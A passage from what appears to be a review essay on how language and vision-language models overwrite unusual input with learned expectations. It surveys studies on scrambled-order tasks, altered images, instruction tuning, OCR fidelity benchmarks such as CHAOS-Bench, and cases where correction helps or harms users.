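The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A score of 1 would mean that days closer together in the new order always had closer activations, and 0 would mean no relation. A second score, calculated in the same way, uses the ordinary order of the week. The table shows averages over ten scrambled orders.

| Model | Days, new order | Days, ordinary order | Months, new order | Months, ordinary order |
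|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Gemma E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The largest model in each family matched the new order best and retained almost nothing of the ordinary order. Some smaller models also followed the new order, and even the smallest Gemma followed the new order of the days. The only clear case of a model favoring the ordinary order was Qwen 9B on days, and that same model followed the new order of the months. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08 on the new order, so it barely represented that order.

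To check that the models used these representations, David and Fomin replaced the activations for the day in the question with those for another day. If the question was about Monday and they inserted the activations for Friday, Gemma 31B always answered with the day after Friday in the scrambled order. When the prompt kept the ordinary week, it always answered Saturday. Only Gemma 12B, Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B passed this test cleanly in both conditions. This result is the paper's best support for its claim that models of any size can form a rough version of the new order but only larger ones use it faithfully.

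The models' answers mostly fit that claim. Those three models always named the next day in the new order correctly, while the weaker ones fell back on the ordinary week. But when the questions asked for the day one to six steps ahead and the models had to answer at once, Gemma 31B was right 57% of the time and Qwen 27B 44%, though both could count the same number of steps through the ordinary week almost without error. When the prompt made them work through the new order one step at a time, they reached 100% and 99%. Even a capable model may therefore accept a new rule completely and still apply it less reliably than the familiar one.

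### Odd images and worked examples

A vision-language model shown a peacock with three legs will often answer that it has two. The model may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but answer from what it learned about birds in training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses examples in the prompt to distinguish these two explanations. If a few examples of other animals with their correct leg counts fix the error, the model must already have been able to count the legs, because examples in a prompt don't change its weights.

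Their test has 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones. The altered images show an animal with the wrong number of legs or the wrong colour, a traffic sign with the wrong shape, or an object in an unusual orientation. The prompts contained up to 32 examples, each with an image, a question and the right answer. The team balanced the answers so that a model couldn't gain by repeating the most common one.

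With 16 examples, accuracy on the altered images rose by 27.2 percentage points for Qwen3-VL 235B and by 15.1 for Qwen3-VL 32B. On ordinary images, it rose by 2.9 points for the 235B model and fell by 1.6 for the 32B model. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of image. The 4B and 8B models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered images.

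A second experiment supports the same interpretation without using examples. The team identified the parts of the image representation that encoded what the animal or sign was (e.g. "peacock") and hid them from the model while it answered. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 95.3% on colour and from 32.1% to 46.3% on leg counting. Hiding the same number of parts at random raised colour accuracy by only 3.5 points and reduced counting accuracy. Evidently, the colour information was already available to the model, and its knowledge of the animal interfered with using it.

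The reason the examples helped is less clear. Many of them showed altered images, so they may have prompted the model to look more carefully, but they were also evidence that odd animals were common in this test. In terms of Bayes' rule, that evidence lowers the prior odds against a three-legged peacock, which would help even a model that looked no more carefully than before. In a control, examples of counting plain shapes, with no animals, raised accuracy on leg counting from 32.1% to 43.5%, compared with 54.4% for the standard examples. About half of the gain therefore came without any evidence that odd animals were common.

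Not all of the improvement involves expectations. Qwen3.5 27B gained 30.3 points overall, the most of the five model families tested, but it also went from 15.0% to 99.9% on the direction of simple drawn shapes. It had no strong expectation to overcome there, so it probably hadn't understood the question at first. Examples also didn't give models an ability they lacked. They helped less when animals had four or five legs, and they didn't consistently improve counting between 8 and 16 plain shapes. Even with examples, Qwen3-VL 32B got only about 76% of the altered images right, up from 61%.

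Wang and colleagues also disagree with Vo and colleagues, who had found that examples hardly helped. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few examples with too little variety in their answers. That is plausible, but it also means that the ability appears only when the model gets enough examples with sufficiently varied answers.

The same responsiveness can hurt performance. When the team shuffled the answers in 32 examples of simple shapes, Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B model stayed at about 64%. As with flipped labels, the examples influenced the larger model more, even when they were wrong.

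### What models do without a warning

In all of these experiments, the model is given a statement or examples indicating that its usual expectations don't apply, whereas a request to transcribe a page usually includes neither. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this difference by comparing two Qwen3-VL models with and without examples. The table gives accuracy on ordinary and altered images combined.

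| Task | 4B, no examples | 32B, no examples | 4B, 16 examples | 32B, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 86.7 | 80.8 | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| Shape | 94.2 | 87.5 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| Leg counting | 30.0 | 33.0 | 36.0 | 53.7 |
| Direction | 58.3 | 77.5 | 65.6 | 84.2 |
| Spatial relation | 60.8 | 69.2 | 60.9 | 72.2 |

The smaller model did better on colour and shape without examples, but with examples the larger model overtook it on colour and drew level on shape. The larger model was therefore at least as able to report these images, though the test without examples alone would have suggested it was worse. The gaps are small, at about 15 images out of 240, and the larger model was ahead on the other three tasks even without examples. Still, the colour and shape results show how both views could be right about the same pair of models, since the first would describe what the larger model does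 by default and the second what it can do when the prompt makes the task clear.

This explanation doesn't cover all the evidence, because several experiments behind the first view also stated the new rule in the prompt. Memo Trap states which word the quotation must end with, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues put the swap of Python names at the top of the prompt. On Redefine, the largest model in every family that McKenzie and colleagues tested did worse than the smallest. These are old models, but *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models also did worse when given new values for physical constants and units of measurement. False confidence rose with scale too, and changing the style of prompt did not stop the models from returning to memorised values.

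Larger models also score higher on other recent tests of plain instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 instructions that go against habits models acquire in fine-tuning, such as requests for deliberately wrong answers or for text with intentional flaws. In English, Qwen3 Instruct scored 30.4% with 30 billion parameters and 40.3% with 235 billion. On intentional flaws, the category closest to copying a misspelling, the smaller model scored 14.0% and the larger 35.7%. The larger model still failed almost two-thirds of the time, even though the instructions were explicit.

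Stating the rule is therefore sometimes enough, but giving examples works more reliably. A single example worked for the largest PaLM model on the prize tasks. An example shows the model how to follow the rule, whereas with only a statement the model has to work that out despite being well practised at doing something else.

Transcription is harder than any of these cases in one respect, because most of the input supports the model's prior. On a page of 500 words with one misprint, the 499 normally spelt words act as examples of the usual rule and make the usual spelling of the misprinted word more probable. In a flipped-label prompt, every example contradicts the prior. Success at following 32 consistent examples is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a single exception.

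Distinguishing default behaviour from ability resolves part of the dispute. It explains why some larger models do worse without guidance and better with it, and it predicts that a warning about misspellings should help a strong model more than a weak one. It doesn't settle whether unprompted overwriting rises with capability, since a model that is better able to set its expectations aside may still not do so unless asked. Some leading closed models rewrite relatively little even without a warning, so default behaviour can evidently change too.

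## The view that training matters more than capability

The third view is that a model's training data, objectives (what the training rewards) and architecture affect its fidelity to its input more than its general ability does. Capability also comes from training, so this has to be a claim about models that do equally well on ordinary tasks. If the view is right, a small model trained on tasks that require close reading could copy an unusual word more faithfully than a much larger general model.

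On this view, training makes a model use its input only where doing so reduces its errors. Ordinary training data contain many cases where the model can produce the right answer from memory, and in those cases ignoring the input adds no errors.

### Instruction tuning

The early evidence comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model further on instructions paired with good responses. This training left Flan-PaLM unable to follow flipped labels. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) suggests this is because prompts in instruction tuning usually describe the task and use meaningful labels, so a model can mark a film review "positive" without looking at the worked examples.

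Their remedy, symbol tuning, removes the instruction and replaces the labels with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar", so only the examples show what the task is. They tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets with about 30,000 symbols, then tested it on other tasks. In the tests with flipped labels, an answer counted as correct if it matched the flipped label, so a higher score meant the model was following the examples. Before symbol tuning, the instruction-tuned models scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion, although the training data contained no flipped labels.

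That raised the models' performance to or above the original PaLM's, but on average only to about chance. This may be partly because the prompts had only four examples per class, compared with 16 in the earlier flipped-label experiments.

The better evidence for the third view comes from prompts with an instruction and arbitrary labels. The tuned 8B model scored 58.2%, compared with 57.0% for the untuned 62B model, and the tuned 62B model scored 71.4%, compared with 70.7% for the untuned 540B model. A short period of training therefore raised scores about as much as an eightfold increase in size. Size still helped, since the tuned 540B model reached 80.0%. However, tuning lowered the 8B model's score by 6.3 points on prompts with an instruction and ordinary labels.

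In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models throughout instruction tuning, not just before and after. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on public instruction datasets. Their tests used biographies with altered details, passages about invented world events, and Memo Trap. In one run, the share of questions for which Llama 2 gave the answer in the context rose from 30% to a peak of 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising long after that decline began. One of the four was SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, but a model can do well on SQuAD while relying partly on memory, because the passages rarely contradict what the model learned in training.

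Capability and fidelity therefore moved in opposite directions while the model's size stayed the same. The tuning erased most of an early gain in fidelity, but fidelity still ended slightly above where it started.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the mix of training examples. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument she played. The model knows nothing about Emmy, so it has to get the answer from the passage. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may already know the answer. Early in tuning, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, so they cause most of the changes to its weights, and it learns to use the passage. Once those errors have shrunk, examples like Einstein's cause most of the changes, and the model can reduce its error on them further by answering from memory.

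The team derived this mathematically only for a one-layer model, under simplifying assumptions. But their experiments rule out some simpler explanations. The decline persisted when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test, when they kept only examples that came with relevant context, and when they instructed the model to prioritize the context.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that instruction tuning made models worse at using supplied text. In the 2024 version of the paper, they report that few instructions in three common datasets depend on such text, and that marking those instructions during tuning improved performance on tasks that require it. The shortage of such examples can't fully explain the decline, since Goyal and colleagues saw one even when every example had relevant context.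 The context apparently also has to contain something the model doesn't already know.

Training can also make a model rely too heavily on its input. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes pretraining experiments on artificial tasks, with prompts that contained different numbers of worked examples. On bitwise and string operations, models trained with more examples depended on them so heavily that misleading examples pushed accuracy towards chance. On another task, mod10, the number of examples made no difference. The paper's explanation is that models rely on the examples when copying the pattern is easier than learning the rule.

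*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) also holds size constant, comparing three more recent base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model received false facts both as single sentences, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," and as short passages with supporting detail, such as a claim that he was drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the false context, in percent.

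| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made the models far more likely to reject the bare sentence, which Pandere and colleagues regard as sensible because it was false and unsupported. But the tuned models nearly always accepted the passage, which was just as false. Tuning had made them sensitive to how a claim was presented, without making them better at recognising falsehoods in general.

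The team also found that mostly the same attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, affected the choice before and after tuning. In the base version of Gemma, suppressing the five heads that most favoured the context lowered context-following by 83 points, whereas suppressing random heads had almost no effect. Tuning seems to have changed how much weight existing components received, which may be why a fairly short stage of training can alter behaviour so much.

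### The effect of the situation

Not all of the variation between experiments comes from training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* proposes that the main influence depends on the situation:

- If a model sees only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most.
- If the model has already committed itself to an answer, what matters most is how firmly it remembers the fact.
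- If the prompt says which source to use, that instruction matters most.

The paper tests this on five models with 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. When one false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first answered from memory and then saw the sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In the second case, all five models kept their answers more often when the subject had more Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 84.6% of the time for the least viewed third of subjects and 53.8% for the most viewed third.

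Models complied almost completely when told to answer only from the document. Telling them to use their own knowledge cut the rate of false answers to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Differences in training could explain that range, but the paper doesn't test this, and the models also differ in capability.

The first prediction has less support than the other two because the experiment never varied the quality of the document. It showed only that popularity made little difference for four of the five models when the document appeared alone. Pandere and colleagues' comparison of sentences and passages tests the prediction more directly and supports it for tuned models. But their small tuned models rejected most one-sentence falsehoods, while the much larger models in this experiment accepted nearly all of them, even about popular subjects. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't make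 every model likely to reject a bare assertion.

### Pages with altered words

These experiments mostly ask what is true, or which label applies. Document models provide a test of fidelity in the strict sense. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, introduced a benchmark called CHAOS-Bench together with a new OCR model from Tencent. They took page images from academic papers and changed one character in two or three words per page, discarding any change that produced a real word. A model then transcribes the page, and its score for that page is:

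page score = altered words that appear in the output / altered words on the page

An altered word counts only if the whole word matches, ignoring capitalization. The final score is the average over all pages, as a percentage. Liu, Li and colleagues later ran their own models on the same test in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026). The table also gives scores on OmniDocBench, which measures accuracy on ordinary documents.

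| Model | Parameters | OmniDocBench | CHAOS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots.ocr | 3B | 90.8 | 3.0 |
| GLM-OCR | 0.9B | 95.2 | 5.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 0.9B | 96.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 3B | 90.3 | 6.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.2B | 95.8 | 6.3 |
| HunyuanOCR-1.5 | 1B | 94.7 | 14.2 |
| MonkeyOCRv2-S | 0.6B | 90.9 | 14.7 |
| MonkeyOCRv2-B | 0.7B | 91.6 | 17.9 |

HunyuanOCR-1.5 led the original comparison with 14.15, more than twice the next best score, yet it kept only about one altered word in seven. As the third view predicts, a model's accuracy on ordinary pages is a poor guide to how many altered words it keeps, and the two 3B models, the largest in the table, did no better than the smaller ones. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 is the most accurate model in the table on ordinary documents, but MonkeyOCRv2-B preserved three times as many altered words.

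A low score does not prove that a model restored the usual spelling, because the benchmark counts misread and omitted words the same way. Neither paper reports how often models restored the original word. But these models make few errors in ordinary text, so generally poor reading is unlikely to explain losses of more than 80%.

It is also unclear why HunyuanOCR-1.5 did better than its rivals. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for faithful transcription. But for plain text the reward depends on edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the output into the reference. On a page of 3,000 characters, correcting a one-character misprint would change the edit distance by only one, so a transcription that corrected it would get almost the same reward as a faithful one. Li and colleagues did not test the reward's effect on CHAOS-Bench separately.

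### Reconstructing the image

MonkeyOCRv2 offers a more controlled test, because its developers changed one part of the training and measured the result. Their work concerns the image encoder, which produces the visual tokens. Most encoders learn from photographs, where the exact shape of a pen stroke seldom matters. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 113 million document images with two objectives, one for producing the text and one for rebuilding the image from the tokens:

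total loss = text loss + λ × reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, and its weight, λ, was 1. The text objective alone lets the encoder discard a stroke if the language component can guess the letter from its neighbours, but the encoder must keep that stroke to rebuild the image.

The smaller MonkeyOCRv2 model scored 12.1 on CHAOS-Bench without reconstruction and 14.7 with it, a gain of 2.6 points. Using a larger encoder, with 113 million parameters instead of 28 million, added another 3.2 points and raised the score to 17.9. MonkeyOCRv2 already had most of its lead over models such as PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 before either change, and the paper does not isolate the cause. The gain from the larger encoder also shows that making a model larger can improve fidelity when the added parameters are used for perception.

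Reconstruction helped much more when images were poor. Liu and colleagues shuffled the characters in some texts and lowered the image resolution in steps from 1288 to 448. At the lowest resolution, reconstruction raised accuracy from 55.4% to 72.1% on shuffled text and from 84.7% to 87.4% on ordinary text. Because both improved, the encoder probably supplied better evidence, and the model's expectations may not have weakened.

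The same small model read scrambled text with 99.7% accuracy at full resolution, but it failed to preserve about six out of seven altered words on CHAOS-Bench. The two tests use different pages and measures, but the contrast suggests that perception isn't the main obstacle. A single misprint among normal words seems much harder to preserve than completely scrambled text.

The training labels may be partly responsible. About 54% of the training images were real documents, which Liu and colleagues labelled by running several OCR models and keeping the transcription that best matched the others. If those models correct misprints, the labels will contain the corrections, and the new model will be trained to overwrite misprints too. For newspapers and handwritten notes, the team also used a language model to remove pages whose text seemed inconsistent in meaning. They did not measure how either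 step affected misprints, but anyone trying to improve fidelity through training has reason to check the labels first.

### Compressing the page

Architecture can also make a model depend on its knowledge of language. DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page into 64 to 400 visual tokens, often less than a tenth of the page's text token count, and a language model then reconstructs the text from them. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the model's accuracy came from the image and how much from knowledge of English.

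They made clean images of the text from 112 English pages and altered the text in several ways. At the sentence level, they replaced important words with absurd ones, so that an article "published" in a magazine became "breadboxed". At the word level, they swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in 10% of words. Finally, they replaced the whole text with random letters. The table gives precision in percent for three modes, of which Tiny uses the fewest visual tokens and Base the most.

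| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd words | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

Every alteration lowered the model's score more when it had fewer visual tokens. Absurd words lowered the score by 11 points in Tiny mode and by less than one in Base mode. As with the blurred signs in SceneFaith, the prior had more influence when the evidence was weaker. A user can therefore make the same model more or less faithful by switching modes, without changing its learned knowledge.

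Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". This goes too far, because a correct inference from partial evidence isn't a hallucination. Random letters are also harder to compress than English, because neighbouring letters give no clue to the next one, so a fixed number of tokens holds less of the page. And the errors on random text often weren't real words, so they don't fit the definition of overwriting. The smaller alterations are more relevant. For example, the model read "ayreadl" as "already" and the shuffled letters "eepetadr" (from "repeated") as "expected".

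The team then compared 13 systems on ordinary text and random letters, counting two modes of DeepSeek-OCR as separate systems. The table shows most of the results.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 0.07B | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 3B | 97.4 | 80.0 |
| MonkeyOCR 1.2B | 1.2B | 96.6 | 71.6 |
| GOT-OCR | 0.58B | 98.0 | 57.7 |
| SmolDocling | 0.125B | 94.3 | 56.8 |
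| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 72B | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7B | 98.1 | 46.9 |
| HunyuanOCR | 1B | 97.8 | 38.0 |
| Nougat | 0.35B | 96.8 | 37.9 |

PaddleOCR-v5, by far the smallest system, lost only 4.9 points. It is a traditional pipeline that recognises characters separately from any modelling of language, while the other systems in the table generate text directly from the image. Those systems did almost equally well on ordinary text, but their scores on random letters ranged from 38% to 80%. SmolDocling matched Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters.

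Liang and colleagues write that all end-to-end models depend severely on language, but MonkeyOCR 3B lost only 17 points. Within the Qwen and MonkeyOCR families, the larger model scored higher on random letters, by ten and eight points respectively. Those gains are smaller than the differences between families, but they show that capability still has some effect.

### How far the case goes

The makers of some of these models also made the tests. Li and colleagues introduced CHAOS-Bench in the same paper as Tencent's HunyuanOCR-1.5, which came first on it, and they chose the other models for the comparison. Liu and colleagues copied the other models' scores from that paper, so their work doesn't check those scores. But their own models, from a different university and company, did better than HunyuanOCR-1.5, which makes it less likely that the benchmark simply favours Tencent's model. Liang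 and colleagues did not test a model of their own.

A more serious gap is that the CHAOS-Bench results cover only OCR specialists. MonkeyOCRv2-B beats GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B on OmniDocBench, but that benchmark measures accuracy on ordinary documents. The evidence that small specialists can be more faithful than large general models comes mainly from the random-letter test, where the largest general model was Qwen2.5-VL 72B, from early 2025. Some newer general models rarely corrected the misspelt signs in SceneFaith, so they might also do well on altered pages.

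The low scores are also a problem for the third view. If training decides fidelity, developers who want faithful transcription should be able to get it, yet the best specialist model still lost more than four-fifths of the altered words. Supporters can answer that developers have mostly trained these models on the wrong examples, or with rewards that barely penalize correcting a misprint. That may be true, but if supporters blame every failure on the wrong training, their view can't be refuted. The best support for it comes from experiments that change little besides the training, and the effects vary greatly. Symbol tuning raised flipped-label scores by 26 to 34 points, while training on image reconstruction preserved fewer than three more altered words in every hundred.

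## The view that overwriting is often the right response

On the fourth view, many outputs that benchmarks count as errors are what the user wanted. Notes contain typing errors, scans contain specks and blur, and documents contain falsehoods. Someone who photographs a menu to see what is for lunch doesn't need the restaurant's spelling mistakes reproduced. If more capable models accurately correct more of these mistakes, a rising rate of overwriting could be an improvement. Even *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, which treats rewriting as a failure of transcription, accepts that it can help and compares it to people's ability to understand words with scrambled letters.

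Expectations can help a model transcribe handwriting. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) transcribed quiz answers from a calculus course at the University of California, Irvine, so that a language model could grade them. On 171 difficult solutions, 84% of the transcriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini were either exactly right or good enough for grading, compared with 55% of those by Mathpix, a tool that mainly transcribes literally. GPT-4.1-mini could use the rest of the working to interpret an unclear symbol, and its prompt specified which problem the student was solving. It made more errors in the separate box for the final answer, where it had little context. The two tools differ in other ways too, so context may not account for the whole gap.

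### Three standards

An output can match what is on the page, what the writer meant, or what is true. Suppose a doctor's note for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis reads "methotrexat 10 mg daily". Patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them.

| Standard | Output |
|---|---|
| What is on the page | methotrexat 10 mg daily |
| What the writer meant | methotrexate 10 mg daily |
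| What is true | methotrexate 10 mg weekly |

The middle row is correct only if the doctor believed the dose was daily. If the doctor meant "weekly" and wrote "daily" by mistake, the last two rows should be the same, and we can't tell from the page which happened. A model takes very little risk in restoring the missing "e", because there is hardly any doubt about it. But changing "daily" to "weekly" is a medical decision, and it could be wrong if the diagnosis on the note is out of date, because some cancer treatments use the drug on consecutive days.

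The right output also depends on who is asking. An investigator trying to find out how a patient was poisoned needs the exact words on the page. A pharmacist searching a database needs the correct name of the drug. A patient who asks when to take the tablets needs to hear that the note looks wrong.

*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a Chinese proofreading test. A medical text contains a misspelt diagnosis of urethritis, but the symptoms it describes point to vaginitis. Models often corrected the spelling and left the diagnosis unchanged. This brought the text closer to what the writer meant, but the diagnosis was still wrong, and without the misspelling a reader has one less reason to doubt it.

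Correcting facts is also much harder than correcting spelling. Kai and colleagues planted wrong dates, amounts and names in professional texts and asked four large models to correct them from memory. Precision, the share of a model's edits that matched the reference correction, was 9% for Qwen3-235B, 18% for Kimi-K2.5 and 24% for GLM-4.7. (The figures for the fourth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, are identical to its scores on another part of the test, which looks like a mistake.) When the models could search for evidence and correct language and facts together, precision rose to 18%, 56% and 53%. The scoring rejected valid corrections that differed from the reference, so the true figures are probably higher. Still, the case for overwriting is much weaker when a model replaces a specific fact from memory than when it fixes a typing error.

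### The same habit in different tasks

*Task Matters* tests GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same material under different standards. Each model is first asked, in several wordings, whether it accepts each possible answer to a question. A question stays in the test only if the model consistently accepts one answer and rejects the alternative.

Each question then comes with a passage that agrees with the model's answer, contradicts it plausibly, or contradicts it implausibly. For instance, a model might believe that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an implausible one is that they came from a dance party. The models use these passages in five kinds of task:

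- copying out the sentence that answers the question, which requires no knowledge of the subject
- answering only from the passage
- ignoring the passage and answering from memory
- combining the passage with memory, and giving both answers if they conflict
- answering from two conflicting passages, and again giving both answers

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the first three. The copying scores give partial credit for overlapping words, and the other scores are accuracy percentages. In one version of the plausible passage, the researchers added an explanation of why the contradictory answer was right.

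| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Use only the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Use only memory | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Contradictions did not impair copying. In the other two tasks, Qwen relied more on memory when the contradiction was implausible than when it was plausible. This raised its accuracy by 23 points when it was told to use memory and lowered it by 29 points when it was told to use the passage. The added explanation had the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 15 points on the passage task and lowering it by 22 on the memory task. Making this model rely more, or less, on its input regardless of the instruction would improve one task and worsen the other.

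The pattern varies between models. Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B answered more accurately from implausible passages than from plausible ones. But every model, including GPT-5.2, lost accuracy on both tasks when the passage contradicted its belief. The steep fall in GPT-5.2's accuracy mentioned earlier comes from the memory task with plausible contradictions. With implausible ones, the model still scored 71.8%. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its belief. The paper calls this the largest such fall, but it also reports a 46-point fall for Qwen2.5-14B.

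The memory task doesn't measure truth, because it counts the model's original answer as correct. One question is about the most common occupation in a place called Kodimunai. According to one passage, many residents fish for a living, while another lists jobs in fields such as IT and medicine. A model that changes its answer after reading a plausible passage fails the task, even if its new answer is better.

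These results support the claim that no single balance between memory and input suits every task. But they undermine the argument that overwriting is a response to what the user needs, because the instructions specified which source to use and the models still drew on the other one.

### When the user needs the mistake

A teacher marking a quiz needs to see what the student got wrong. In the Irvine course, GPT-4.1-mini sometimes corrected students' mistakes as it transcribed them, and sometimes wrote full solutions for boxes that students had left blank or nearly blank. Clearer prompts and printed labels inside the boxes suppressed the invented solutions. After Yu and colleagues told the model not to correct errors, corrections remained in fewer than 2% of samples. That is a small drawback given how much better the transcriptions are, but it affects the students who made mistakes, who may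 receive marks they did not earn and never learn what they misunderstood.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* found the same kind of instruction only partly effective. When told to transcribe altered pages exactly, two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models made 30% to 50% fewer of the errors caused by the alterations. But their word error rate on unaltered pages (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference text) rose from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.25% to 0.34% for Qwen3.5-4B.

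Ordinary accuracy scores barely change when a model corrects a misprint or a wrong sign in a page of algebra. *When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (Seong, Liermann and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a score called PINK, in which a language model grades a transcription against a rubric and deducts marks for over-correction. The paper uses PINK to evaluate 15 vision-language models on FERMAT, a collection of handwritten school mathematics with deliberate errors.

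PINK's ranking differed substantially from that of BLEU, a standard measure of how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference. GPT-4o lost many marks for aggressive correction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked as the most faithful. Human experts preferred PINK's judgements to BLEU's by 55.0% to 39.5%, a clear but not overwhelming margin. This preference is more informative than the change in ranking, because any score that penalises correction will lower the rank of models that correct a lot.

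PINK also depends on a language model as its grader, and graders can have the same fault. In one example from *Task Matters*, GPT-4o was told to judge whether an answer matched a reference answer, without checking facts. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The graded answer also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, which was true but not what it had been asked to judge.

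Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, found a related problem when models describe pupils' work instead of transcribing it. Their test has 2,030 images of handwritten or drawn answers to school mathematics problems, with questions such as how many triangles the pupil drew. All 11 models, released in 2025 by four companies, did worse when the pupil's work contained a mistake. Some problems might simply be harder both to solve and to describe, so the team compared answers to the same problem using a regression:

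score = baseline + β × (1 if the work is correct, 0 if not) + problem effect + residual

The problem effect accounts for some problems being harder to describe than others, so β is the difference between correct and incorrect work. This difference ranged from about 6 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10 for Llama 4 Scout. It was smaller for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1, but barely changed between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Messy handwriting doesn't explain it, because when one of the researchers redrew 336 of the images neatly, all four models tested on them still did worse on the incorrect work.

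Expectations explain at least some of these errors. In one case a pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and the model answered 9, the number in a correct solution. When four models misdescribed incorrect work, 29% to 35% of their answers matched what most of the correct solutions showed. Some of those matches may be coincidences, and Lucy and colleagues do not estimate how many would occur by chance. Descriptions of correct work are also easier to guess from the problem alone, so a model can score well on them without looking closely.

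### Archives and finished text

Historians also need mistakes left in place. The documents in *When Low CER is Not Enough* come mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, and people use the archive to investigate human rights abuses. The researchers told every model whose prompt they could set to preserve spelling. Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, still corrected "avejas" while leaving "permamentes" as written. "Avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep), so correcting spelling can involve choosing between meanings.

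In more serious changes, models added people to lists and replaced names and countries with others, usually where the text was clearly legible. A wrong name reads as naturally as the right one and adds only a few characters to the error count. The paper argues that a transcription with small recognition errors may be better than one with silent corrections.

That argument is strongest for names and weaker for whole pages. On the median page, Qwen 3.6 got 5% of words wrong, while DocTR, the traditional system that preserves misspellings, got 25% wrong. A historian searching thousands of pages for a place might reasonably choose Qwen. The paper gives examples of corrections and substitutions but doesn't count them, so it can't show how often Qwen's fluent errors would mislead someone.

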